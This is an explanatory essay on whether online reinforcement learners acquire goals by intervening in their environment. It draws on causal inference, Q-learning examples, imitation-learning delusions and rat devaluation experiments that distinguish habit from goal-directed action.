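# Do reinforcement-learning agents have goals because they intervene in their environment?

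## The question and the ideas it needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and adjusts. Such systems have reached human level at Atari video games and surpassed it at Go, and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to describe how dopamine neurons fire in mammals. Engineers routinely call these systems agents and talk about their goals, but philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether these descriptions are literally true.

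One argument that it is true starts from how the systems learn. A typical reinforcement learner does more than watch. It does something to its surroundings and finds out what happens, much as an experimenter would, and it is tempting to think that anything which pokes at the world and keeps whatever works must be after something. In steps, the argument is this:

1. A reinforcement learner that learns from its own actions as it goes intervenes in its environment.
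2. By intervening, it learns what its actions cause.
3. It uses what it has learned to get more reward.
4. So it has a goal.

Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, describe reinforcement learning as selecting interventions that maximise reward, and argue that a learner finds out the effects of its actions from its own experience. The further step from earning reward to having a goal is closer to the view of Butlin (2022), who argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning is the kind of process that gives rise to goals.

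Every step has critics. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) restricts the word "intervention" to actions that intentionally exploit a causal relationship to bring about a desired effect. By that definition, artificial learners mostly act without intervening. Lansdell (2020), in *Towards intervention-centric causal reasoning in learning agents*, makes the related complaint that "intervene on X" is not among the movements available to a system with a body. A critic can also grant that the learner intervenes but doubt how much it learns by doing so, since it may discover that an action brings reward without discovering why. The claim that the learner uses its knowledge to get more reward is harder to defend once training stops. Engineers often keep a trained system running with no further learning, and such a system may pursue something other than what its designers meant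 it to learn from the reward.

The inference from more reward to a goal attracts the most criticism. An agent can earn reward through mere habit, and several different goals may fit the same behaviour equally well. Perhaps a goal exists only relative to an observer who finds it useful to posit one. If a system could acquire a goal without intervening, intervention would not be what distinguishes systems that have goals from those that don't.

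### The learning loop

In the standard picture, a learner and an environment interact in a loop. The environment includes everything the learner cannot change at will, which for a robot may include parts of its own body. On each turn, the learner observes the state of the environment, for instance the pixels on a game screen. Its policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, selects an action, such as pushing the joystick. The environment moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and usually chance. The learner then observes the new state, receives a reward and updates its policy.

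The learning rule promotes cumulative reward, the total over a whole stretch of play, in which later rewards usually count somewhat less. An action can therefore be worth taking even if it brings no immediate reward. In Haas's example from *Reinforcement learning*, only drinking the coffee is rewarding, but grinding the beans still has value because there is no coffee without it.

How does credit get from the coffee back to the grinder? One common method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action it shifts that estimate in the direction of an error:

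R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and Q(s′, a′) is the current estimate for the best action in the new state. In a made-up game with two doors, the left door gives a reward of 1 and ends the game. The right door gives no reward but leads to a room with a button that gives a reward of 10. All estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each update closes half of the error. On the first trip through the right door, the error is zero, so the door's estimate stays at zero. Pressing the button then gives an error of 10 and raises the button's estimate to 5. On the second trip, the error for the right door is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The left door's estimate can never exceed 1, so a learner that picks the higher estimate will now go right, even though the left door gives a larger immediate reward.

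DQN, a 2015 system that played Atari games, combined Q-learning with a deep neural network. It used the screen as its state and the game score as its reward. It learned each game separately and lost its skill at one when trained on another.

Much of the later argument depends on distinguishing the learner from its policy. The learner is the whole system that acts, receives feedback and updates, and the policy is the rule it follows at a given moment. If engineers switch off the updating when performance is good enough, the result is a frozen policy, which still turns observations into actions but no longer changes with experience. If somebody secretly swapped what lies behind the two doors, the learner would lose some points and then change its behaviour, while the frozen policy would keep going right.

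Reinforcement learning is usually contrasted with supervised learning. AlexNet, for example, is a supervised image classifier from 2012 that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. During training, it assigns a probability to each category for a given picture. The training procedure then supplies the correct label and adjusts the network to make that label more probable next time. Butlin identifies two differences from reinforcement learning. First, AlexNet's feedback gives the correct answer, whereas a reward only scores the learner's answer. Second, AlexNet's output has no effect on which picture comes next, so AlexNet cannot improve its results by steering toward particular pictures.

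In online reinforcement learning, the learner generates its own data. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a cycle in which the current policy is used to collect new experience, which is then used to improve the policy. In offline learning, the algorithm must find a good policy from a fixed record of states, actions and rewards, usually from someone else's behaviour, without collecting more data. Engineers use offline learning where experiments are too expensive or put people at risk, as in healthcare and driving. A system can use both methods at different times. The Go program AlphaGo first learned from a record of games by human masters, then played against itself. Schulte and Poupart still count a learner as online if it stores and revisits its own past games, because the experience is its own.

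The four-step argument covers only online learners. An offline learner never interacts with the environment it is learning about, so if it could still have a goal, that would be a problem for the view that intervening is what creates goals.

### Seeing and setting

Defining an intervention requires a way to write down causes. A structural causal model does this with a list of variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting (0 to 3) if the gas is connected, and zero otherwise. The flame equals the gas level if someone has pressed the igniter, and zero otherwise. If there is meat on the grill, the flame determines how well it cooks. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect turns the equations into a graph. Most models also include chance,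 through background factors with a probability distribution. An intervention overrides one equation and leaves the others alone. Suppose the knob is at high and someone sets the flame to low by other means, written do(Flame = 1). The encyclopedia suggests kerosene and a match. The meat comes out rare, and the knob stays at high. If someone had only observed a low flame, it would normally be evidence that somebody had turned the knob down.

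Seeing which treatment patients get and setting it oneself can lead to opposite conclusions about which treatment is better. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1, and patients whose ages are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to the oldest fifth and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients on treatment 0 recover if their age is below 0.4, and patients on treatment 1 recover if it is below a lower cut-off, such as 0.3. So treatment 0 is never worse and sometimes better. But an onlooker sees 37.5% of patients recover on treatment 1 and none on treatment 0, because only the oldest patients get treatment 0. If someone assigns the treatments without regard to age, 40% recover on treatment 0 and 30% on treatment 1. In the notation, P(recovery | treatment 0) is 0, while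 P(recovery | do(treatment 0)) is 0.4.

Age is a confounder here, meaning that it affects both the treatment and the outcome but the onlooker does not see it. A randomised controlled trial deals with confounders by choosing the treatment at random, for example with a coin flip. Schulte and Poupart think that an online learner escapes them instead because it has access to whatever its own choices depend on. They compare an athlete, who knows about her own injury when she decides whether to shoot, with a coach who sees the shots and the misses but not the injury. Unlike the coach, the athlete can allow for the injury when judging whether shooting works.

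### Who intervenes on what

In the athlete and clinic examples, someone sets a variable to get a result or to learn about the world. Experimenters also intervene to learn about the learner, and the two activities are easy to confuse. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where both can occur. A mouse starts on the middle square of three and can go left or right, but it slips on ice and ends up going the opposite way one time in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%.

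The mouse makes a learner's intervention when it goes right and finds out whether it has got the cheese. Over repeated trials, it can discover that going right is more likely to get it the cheese. An experimenter makes an observer's intervention by changing the odds, so that the cheese is on the left nine times in ten, and running many more trials to see whether the mouse changes direction. The mouse gets new experience from this too, but the experimenter makes the change, and does so to learn about the mouse.

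A learner's own interventions may help explain how it comes to have a goal, if it does, while an observer's interventions help others find out whether it has one. Either kind can happen without the other. An experimenter can rewire a heater so that it cools the room and then watch what the thermostat does, even though the thermostat has never learned anything. A mouse in an empty barn keeps learning even though nobody is there to test it. Kenton and colleagues define agents by how they would respond to changes like the rewiring, but even on their view the mouse is disposed to respond whether or not anyone tests it. An experiment might therefore give good evidence that a system has a goal without showing whether the system's own interventions gave it that goal.

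### The usual cases

Writers on agency often use the same few examples, and a definition of a goal should give a sensible result for each.

- **The rock.** It happens to be the right size to block a pipe, and it would stay just as it is if the pipe were wider.
- **The thermostat.** It turns on the heating when the room is cold, but any fitting of means to ends was its designers' work.
- **The image classifier.** AlexNet learns from feedback, though its outputs do not affect what it sees next.
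- **The randomised trial.** It sets a variable and yields causal knowledge, yet hardly anyone would credit the trial itself with a goal.
- **The rat at the lever.** It presses a lever that has delivered food before, perhaps for the sake of the food and perhaps out of habit.
- **The game-playing network.** DQN learns online from the score, and it fits the four-step argument better than anything else on the list.

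### Function, reward and goal

Something can have a function without being an agent. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can do it well or badly, whereas a glacier affects its surroundings but isn't supposed to do anything. Butlin points out that the heart is still not an agent. He says the same of AlexNet, which performs the function of classifying images but pursues no goal.

Receiving a reward is part of how someone has set up the learning, in which the system gets a number and is then updated. In machine learning, a researcher designs that number to convey what the system should achieve, so in the first instance the reward reflects what the researcher wants. Animals have no such researcher, and Haas reports a lively debate over how a brain gets from the taste of an apple to anything like a reward. Many people in the field nevertheless accept the reward hypothesis, that everything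 we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of a reward signal.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) distinguishes rewards from goals. It treats reward as a notation for goals, whose meaning lies in which policies the reward ranks above others. Different rewards can therefore express the same goal. For example, doubling every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. Some goals can't be expressed by rewards that depend only on the current situation and not on the history. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem by Abel and other colleagues, which shows that even in finite environments, there are sets of acceptable policies that no such reward ranks above all the unacceptable ones.

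In a simple example, a robot passes through two rooms, one after the other, and its owner wants it to turn the same way in both, either left or right. If the reward depends only on the room and the turn, the totals for left-left and right-right add up to the same amount as the totals for left-right and right-left, because both sums contain the same four numbers. So no such reward can make both policies the owner likes score higher than both policies the owner dislikes.

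Abel and Ho use "goal" to mean a representation that steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it and that combines with new knowledge. For example, someone who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. Butlin uses the word in a less demanding sense, to mean a standard of success that applies to a whole system because of how it learned. He warns that this is not an account of what a person has in mind when acting, or of the contrast psychologists draw between goal-directed behaviour and habit. DQN could easily have a goal in Butlin's sense but not in Abel and Ho's.

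## What a learner's interventions are, and what they teach it

The first step of the argument is that an online learner intervenes in its environment. But most of a learner's actions are not interventions in the strict sense used in structural causal models.

A probabilistic causal model has one term for each variable, which gives the probability of each of its values given its direct causes. Multiplying the terms gives the probability of any combination of values for all the variables. The intervention do(A = a) replaces only A's term, making A equal to a with certainty, which removes the arrows into A. P(Y | do(A = a)) is the probability of Y in this altered model. The value of A is then no longer evidence about its usual causes, as with the grill flame that someone lights with a match.

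In a causal graph, a learner's action normally keeps the arrows from its causes. DQN pushes the joystick left because of what is on the screen, and it could hardly play well otherwise. The arrows disappear only when a learner explores by picking an action at random, which many learners do on a small fraction of turns. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, see a causal model as a tool for a limited agent, and think such an agent does well to treat its own actions as interventions even if they have causes. That may be good advice, but an agent that follows it won't always get the right answers.

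### When acting is as good as intervening

Schulte and Poupart give a condition under which it will. Let X be what the learner has observed, A its action and Y whatever happens next. If X includes all the direct causes of A, then

P(Y | do(A = a), X) = P(Y | A = a, X)

The left side is what an experimenter would find by forcing the action. The right side is only a tally of what followed when the learner took action a in situation X. They agree because the original model and the altered one differ in a single term, the probability of a given its causes. Once X fixes those causes, that term is the same for every possible outcome, so it cancels out. The learner can therefore learn what would happen if someone cut the arrows into its action, without cutting them itself. It must have taken the action in that situation at least occasionally, because otherwise it has no outcomes to tally.

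In an invented example, half of all players are healthy and half are injured. Healthy players shoot 80% of the time when they get the chance, and injured players 20%. A healthy player's shot scores with probability 0.3 and an injured player's with probability 0.1. If 1,000 players each get one chance to shoot, the 500 healthy ones take 400 shots and score 120 goals, and the 500 injured ones take 100 shots and score 10. A coach who cannot see injuries counts 130 goals from 500 shots and estimates the probability of scoring at 0.26.

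If the coach ordered all 1,000 players to shoot, the healthy ones would score 150 goals and the injured ones 50, a rate of 0.20. The coach's estimate of 0.26 is too high because the players who choose to shoot are mostly healthy. Players who know their own condition avoid this error. Healthy players find that they score on 30% of their shots and injured players on 10%, and an experimenter who forced each group to shoot would get the same two figures. If a pass leads to a goal 15% of the time, an injured player who trusted the coach's estimate would shoot even though passing was better.

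Schulte and Poupart justify the condition for online learners by saying that an agent is transparent to itself, so that it is aware of the causes of its own actions. For a system like DQN, this awareness is closer to record-keeping than to introspection. Apart from random exploration, each action depends only on the screen, which the system records along with the action and the reward.

The premise is less likely to hold for people and robots. An athlete may have an injury that she hasn't noticed but that makes her both less inclined to shoot and more likely to miss. She is then in the coach's position when it comes to her own behaviour. A robot has the same problem if it has no battery gauge and a low battery affects both which moves it makes and how well they work. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a remedy for agents with biases of their own, in which the agent considers what it was about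 to do before it decides what to do. An athlete who notices that she is inclined to pass could treat that as a sign that she may be injured.

Even a fully transparent learner may learn only the effects of its own movements, and not the causal relationships it exploits. Lansdell gives the example of a broom that falls against a light switch just before the light comes on. A person who sees this can infer that pressing the switch would also turn on the light. An ordinary trial-and-error learner has to hit the switch itself, and may then know only that light follows a certain arm movement in a certain place.

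### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

The distinction between seeing and doing also matters for systems that learn by watching before they act. Engineers sometimes build an agent by training a sequence model, which predicts the next item in a sequence, on records of an expert at work, and then having the system carry out the actions it predicts. A language model is a sequence model whose items are fragments of text.

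*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses a small game to show what can go wrong when a model learns by watching an expert and then acts itself. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, with equal chances. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model observes which box the expert opens and what comes out, but not what the expert knew. It learns to predict that the opened box contains the prize, which is always correct while the expert is choosing. When the model has to choose, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because box 1 always contained the prize when the expert opened it, although the true chance is now one half.

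Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion and correct it by treating the model's own action as an intervention. They write that "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects." The intervention do(A = 1) removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice, so choosing box 1 leaves the probability that the prize is there at one half. The model learns where the prize is only when the box opens.

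They also tried both methods on a row of slot machines, with a model of an expert who knew which machine paid best. When the model treated its past choices as evidence of which machine was best, it tended to repeat them, as if the expert had made them. In two of three runs it settled on the wrong machine. When it treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines, and by the end of all three runs it was mostly playing the best one. These results fit the theory's predictions, though three runs of twenty rounds illustrate the theory more than they test it.

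*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (Ortega and Braun, 2009) compares an agent's actions to data that a statistician simulates from her own model. She would never add the simulated data to the real data and refit the model, because the simulated data only reflect the model's existing assumptions. But if someone responds to her simulation with new data, she can learn from the response. The paper's agent keeps several hypotheses about its environment, picks one at random in proportion to its current probability, and takes the action that suits that hypothesis. It then updates the probabilities using only the environment's response.

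This repair requires knowing what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to be in it, the expert's record would look the same, but the model's prediction of a prize every time would be correct. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, show that a model can do without this knowledge if it is trained further on the results of its own actions. They trained a model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the settings were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts had the whole code and the model didn't, so it greatly overestimated the chance that the lock would open once it had flipped the last switches. After it trained on its own attempts, with the failures labelled, a measure of this overconfidence fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The model had learned what its actions did,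 but its success rate rose only from 16% to 17%.

Records can mislead a learner even when the expert knows nothing that the learner doesn't. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, starting with a heart wins half the time, and any other sequence loses. A model watches players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, because the rest choose a heart later. Two-thirds of all winners therefore started with a heart, so a model that imitates winners will start with a heart two times out of three. It would do better to start with a diamond, because it would then imitate the winners by choosing two more diamonds and would always win. If it repeatedly plays and retrains on the games it wins, its chance of starting with a diamond rises from a third to a half, then to two-thirds,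 then to four-fifths. By acting, it gets data that reflect its own later choices instead of those of the players it watched.

### What watching cannot settle

In these games, a learner that only watches is wrong about something it could have found out by acting. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves the stronger result that in some cases no method of learning from the record could do better, however much data it has. The proof uses two environments and two actions. In both environments, action 0 gives a payoff of ½. Action 1 gives 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second. The demonstrator always takes action 0, so the records from the two environments are identical.

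The measure of failure is regret, the gap between the best possible payoff and the payoff the learner gets. Suppose a learner that has only the record takes action 1 with probability p. Its expected regret is (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second. Whatever p is, at least one of these is ¼ or more, so the learner minimizes its worst-case regret by tossing a coin. A learner that copies the demonstrator always takes action 0, so its worst-case regret is ½. A learner that tries action 1 once and sees the result knows which environment it is in and can choose with zero regret from then on.

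Even a record that includes both actions can fail to show which environment produced it. In Yu's second example, the demonstrator takes both actions equally often, whereas nobody took action 1 in the first. The demonstrator sees a coin toss that the learner cannot see, and takes action 1 on heads and action 0 on tails. In one environment, the action determines the outcome. In the other, the coin determines the outcome and the action makes no difference. Both produce the same record, in which action and outcome always match. If someone takes action 1 without looking at the coin, the outcome will be 1 every time in the first environment and half the time in the second. A single try might not be enough to tell the environments apart, but a few would be.

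Each of the two examples breaks one of the requirements of Schulte and Poupart's equation. The record in the first has no instances of one of the actions, and the record in the second omits a cause of the action. Intervening is only one way to learn what actions do, because a learner can also learn their effects from a record that meets both requirements. Schulte and Poupart's example is AlphaGo's first stage of training, on games between human masters. Go has no hidden information, so the program could see the same board as the players whose moves it studied. As the card game suggests, though, a master's move may have led to a win partly because of the master's later moves.

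### Learning from other people's experiments

A learner can also study interventions that somebody else has made. Lansdell describes three lights that can be wired up in two ways. In the first, light 1 turns on light 2 a moment later, and light 2 then turns on light 3. In the second, light 1 turns on both of the others, but light 3 takes twice as long. If light 2 never comes on by itself, an onlooker sees the same sequence either way. Switching on light 2 by hand shows which arrangement it is, because light 3 follows only in the first. Lansdell rewarded neural networks for naming the right arrangement. The networks learned this within a few thousand trials when they could switch the lights themselves, and also when they could only see which lights something else had switched.

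In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues asked whether a system could learn how to experiment without ever having done so itself. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, and changed the causal links between them from one episode to the next. In each world, an expert program first set every variable in turn to see what else changed. It then received a cue to maximise one of them, say E, and set whichever variable would raise E the most. The researchers trained a neural network on records of these episodes to predict the expert's actions. They left out of the training data every world in which D influenced E, even indirectly.

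The network then acted for itself in worlds where E depended most strongly on D. It carried out the experiments, used the link it had never encountered in training, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had given E its highest value so far or relying on correlations, would also have earned some reward, but the network's choices matched the expert's more closely than they matched any of these rules. In a version with ten variables and a cue marking the five that mattered, it also learned to experiment on only those five, including in combinations that were new to it.

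The same researchers tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. It had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture determined which object in a group would bring a reward. The four worked examples in its prompt covered only two of these properties. Chinchilla could handle the third only when the examples included explanations or written-out reasoning.

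These results have limits that matter for the argument about goals. The worlds were tiny, and the network had to intervene when it was tested because it could not identify the links in a new world by watching alone. Although the network was passive during training, it learned from a record full of the expert's interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental data in a scientific paper remain interventional for someone who only reads the paper. They still expect active training to produce more robust strategies.

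Later papers examine both what language models learn from reading and how they experiment. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) attributes a language model's causal knowledge to scientific text, whose regularities track real causes because the writers understood them. *CausaLab* (2026) tests language models as experimenters on a hidden causal model that is new in every episode, so remembered facts don't help. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) pairs each person who chooses their own tests with another who only watches those tests, which separates the value of the data from the value of choosing the tests. The study also had six language models, including GPT-5, choose their own tests. Chinchilla is still the cleaner case for studying what passive training can do, because developers now often add reinforcement learning after the passive stage.

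If Lampinen and colleagues' network has a goal when it raises E, a system can come to have a goal without intervening during its training. If the network doesn't have a goal, a system can intervene, discover the effects and use them to get more reward without having one. Someone who takes the second view needs to say what the network lacks, and the most likely answer is a history of learning from the effects of its own outputs. That history would then be important, and intervening would be only a part of it.

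### Effects without a preference

A system can also learn by intervening without having a goal on any account of what goals are. Suppose a program controls a robot arm, picks every movement by rolling a die and records what happens. Nothing in the environment influences its actions, so they are interventions in the strictest sense and its data are free of confounding. It may become very good at predicting what each movement will do, but it keeps choosing by die roll and never makes a movement because of what it will bring about. A randomised drug trial is similar, except that it serves the doctors' goal.

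A more sophisticated program might choose whichever movement it expects to be most informative. It intervenes no more than the die-roller does, but it favours some results over others. That makes it more tempting to say that it has a goal, namely to reduce its uncertainty.

A defender of the four-step argument can reply that nobody meant to infer a goal from intervening alone, and that the third step, in which the learner uses what it has learned to get more reward, rules out the die-roller. That is fair, but the argument then depends on the reward and what the learner does with it, rather than on the interventions. The two are separate for Lampinen and colleagues' expert, which performs the same kind of experiments whichever variable it will have to maximise and gets the cue only afterwards. Nothing in the experiments favours E over B. Yu's learners likewise get the payoff scale from outside,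 and without it the discovery that action 1 produces a 1 would give them no reason to take or avoid action 1.

A learner can use interventional data to learn the effects of its actions, but this knowledge has gaps. By acting, a player can learn how often shots and passes lead to goals. Schulte and Poupart show that this is not enough to answer a question asked in hindsight, such as whether a pass would have worked on the occasion when the shot failed. The failed shot is a clue to things the player couldn't see, such as whether the goalkeeper was fit, and to use the clue, the player needs a model of how those things affect the result. A table of average results is not such a model, though some theorems imply that sufficiently capable agents must have learned one.

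A better model would still not give the learner a preference. A player bribed to lose and a player who wants to win can both know that a healthy player's shot scores 30% of the time, an injured player's shot 10% and a pass 15%. The player who wants to win shoots when healthy and passes when injured, and the bribed player does the opposite.

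## Goal-directed action, habit and intention

The bribed player and the honest one know the same things about shots and passes, so an observer can only tell them apart by what they do. Psychologists have a harder version of this problem with rats that press a lever, because two rats can do the same thing for different reasons. One may press because it wants the food and knows that pressing brings it, while another may press out of habit whenever it sees the lever. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change something and see which rat stops.

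Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a standard they had proposed five years earlier. An animal's action should be explained by the animal's goal only if experiments show that the action depends on both a belief that it causes a particular outcome and a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a more recent theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these requirements the belief criterion and the desire criterion.

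Each criterion has its own test, and both tests are interventions by the observer. To test for the desire, the experimenter makes the outcome worthless (outcome devaluation), for example by letting the rat eat its fill beforehand. To test for the belief, the experimenter breaks the link between action and outcome (contingency degradation), for example by delivering the food whether or not the rat presses. *The three principles of action* describes a harsher version in which pressing stops the food from coming. In either test, a goal-directed rat should stop pressing, while a rat acting from habit should continue.

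### A rat, a lever and two foods

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and also gave them a second kind that did not depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for and a control group an aversion to the free food. A standard way to create such an aversion is to let a rat eat the food and then make it ill with an injection of lithium chloride. Finally, both groups could press the lever again, but no food came.

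The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because both groups had acquired an aversion and a later test confirmed that the aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced, not just that pressing was a good thing to do.

The experimenters withheld the food because each delivery would have taught the rats something new. A rat that presses from habit could get a pellet that now disgusts it and press less next time only because of that bad experience. *Stimulus control of habits* reports that rats given an aversion treatment pressed as much as untreated rats while no food came, but pressed less once pressing produced food again. An experimenter who ran only the test with food would have wrongly concluded that their pressing was goal-directed. Without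 food, a rat can respond to the devaluation only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings this food and that this food is now bad.

The same rat can change from one kind of behaviour to the other. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, review experiments in which devaluation reduced pressing after moderate training but had no effect after extensive training. Heavily trained rats stayed sensitive to devaluation if their dorsolateral striatum was damaged, while damage to parts of the prefrontal cortex made even moderately trained rats insensitive. Rats that could use two actions to get two different foods stayed sensitive however long they trained.

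This is a problem for the argument that an agent has goals because it intervenes in its environment. A heavily trained rat has acted and seen the results far more often than a moderately trained one, yet in the simple task it is the one that presses from habit.

### When an animal fails the test

Heyes and Dickinson use a pigeon to illustrate a failure of the belief criterion. The pigeon had started pecking at a small visual signal that regularly came before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If it had believed that pecking affected the food, getting food by holding back should have taught it to keep holding back. Its return to pecking suggests that it was responding to the signal and not to the consequences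 of its pecks.

Ordinary Q-learning would do better than the pigeon here. Its estimate for pecking would fall towards zero and its estimate for holding back would rise, until it settled on holding back. But it would learn to do so by experiencing the new arrangement, so the result wouldn't show that it had any belief about what pecking causes.

A negative result can also mislead, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that press for sugar solution when hungry and are then made thirsty. Thirst changes their desire for the solution, and with it their pressing, only if they have previously consumed both the solution and ordinary food pellets while thirsty. A researcher who didn't know this would attribute unchanged pressing to habit.

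Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found a similar complication with illness. They taught thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. The next day, rats that had become ill straight after the session performed the second action less than rats that had become ill six hours later, but performed the first just as much. In another experiment, every rat became ill straight after the session, and half of them then tasted the solution again before the test. Those rats also cut back on the first action. It seems that a rat may need to taste something and find that it no longer likes it before it cuts back on the earlier steps towards getting it.

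Heyes and Dickinson accept that no single experiment is decisive. They still want conditions under which scientists would stop talking about an animal's beliefs and desires, because that habit is so hard to break. People are tempted to say that even a sunflower wants the light. Well-adapted behaviour looks rational in the conditions it is adapted to, so only unusual conditions can show whether the individual is reasoning about consequences.

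### Stored values and computed values

Daw and colleagues explain habits and goal-directed actions by two kinds of reinforcement learning. A model-free learner, such as DQN, stores only a value estimate for each action in each situation, as Q-learning does. A model-based learner stores what each action leads to and how good each outcome is. To choose, it works out the value of an action by following the possible consequences forward, step by step.

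The stored number is quick to use, but it doesn't show which outcome it came from. An estimate of 1 could stand for food, water or points in a game. If the food becomes worthless, the number stays the same until the learner takes the action again and observes the new result.

Suppose a model-free learner has a stored value of 1 for pressing a lever for food and 0.2 for doing something else, and always takes the action with the higher value. Its learning rate is 0.1, so each update moves the stored value a tenth of the way toward the reward received. The food then becomes worthless. The first press brings a reward of 0, so the stored value falls to 0.9. The second press lowers it to 0.81, and after n presses it is 0.9ⁿ. The value is still 0.206 after 15 presses, so the learner switches only after the 16th, when it falls to 0.185.

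A model-based learner that is told of the change switches at once, without first having to press the lever. Its model predicts that pressing leads to food with probability 1, and food is now worth 0, so the learner values pressing at 1 × 0 = 0, which is less than 0.2.

The delay grows when the reward is more steps away. If the learner must press the lever and then go to a food tray, the value of pressing depends on the stored value of going to the tray, so that value has to fall first. With both values starting at 1, the same learning rate and no discounting, the learner makes 29 trips before it stops pressing the lever.

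The example also shows why the groups would press equally often in a test like Adams and Dickinson's if pressing were a habit. The test delivers no food, so a press brings a reward of 0 whether or not the rat has an aversion. Two model-free learners, one with the aversion and one without, would both press 16 times and then stop.

Some evidence suggests that the two distinctions match in people. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* reports that people chose a picture less often after the outcome it led to had lost its value, even though they received no outcomes during the test. The same people also did a task in which a first choice usually led to one second stage and occasionally to another. If a reward follows an unusual move, a model-free learner repeats its first choice because that choice was rewarded. A model-based learner tends to change it because the other choice usually leads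 to the stage where the reward came. The participants' choices showed this model-based pattern, along with a general tendency to repeat whatever had just been rewarded.

### An objection from habit

DQN satisfies the first three steps of the argument, but it uses only stored values. By the psychologists' standard it has only habits, so the conclusion that it has a goal doesn't follow.

One can reply that the standard is too narrow. Butlin, who bases goals on a history of learning, holds that model-free learners have goals. Daw and colleagues themselves describe the brain's two systems as pursuing the same ends by different means, with each more accurate in some circumstances. On their account, the brain relies on whichever system gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. Stored values make poor use of limited experience, while long chains of prediction accumulate errors. A habit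 can therefore be a sensible way to get what one wants, as long as circumstances don't change much.

*Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, a forum post on AI safety, compares a noughts-and-crosses player that searches through possible moves with one that looks up each move in a giant table. The two play identically, but only the first seems driven by a goal. A commenter replied that powerful model-free systems also seem goal-directed, such as OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play complex video games. The commenter saw a smooth spectrum between habit and goal-directedness.

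Skilled play is weak evidence of goal-directed action, though, for the reason Heyes and Dickinson give about well-adapted animals. A system trained on a game will look purposeful in that game however it chooses its moves. A better test is how it would play if a win suddenly became worthless. A model-free system would keep winning until it had lost enough reward to learn that winning had no value.

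A model-free learner can pass the devaluation test if it can observe how full its stomach is and its training included many meals on both a full and an empty stomach. It will have stored a high value for pressing when hungry and a low one for pressing when full. If an experimenter feeds it before the test, it will stop pressing at once, even though it has no model of what pressing leads to. To distinguish it from a learner that has such a model, the experimenter needs a change that the training didn't cover.

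The passively trained network of Lampinen and colleagues is the reverse case. Its cue came only after its experiments, so it could not rely on a stored value for each action and had to use what it had found out about the actions' effects. The devaluation test requires nearly the same thing. A learner can apparently have whatever the test detects without having intervened during training, and can lack it despite a long history of intervening.

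### Intention without planning

Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, agree that a trained model-free agent just looks up what to do, but argue that it can still intend outcomes. "System 1" thinking is fast and automatic, while "System 2" thinking is slow and deliberate. People rely on System 1 for much of what they do, and nobody concludes that most of their everyday actions are unintentional. Similarly, in law, a person who kills in a sudden loss of control may be less culpable, but is not innocent. But someone who does harm while asleep may be acquitted, and Ashton and Franklin acknowledge that if model-free agents resemble sleepwalkers, perhaps they can't act intentionally.

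They also have a practical reason for wanting to find intent in such systems. Some offences, including many kinds of fraud, are defined by the offender's intent, so the law could not apply them to a system without intent. The need for a workable standard doesn't show that model-free agents meet one.

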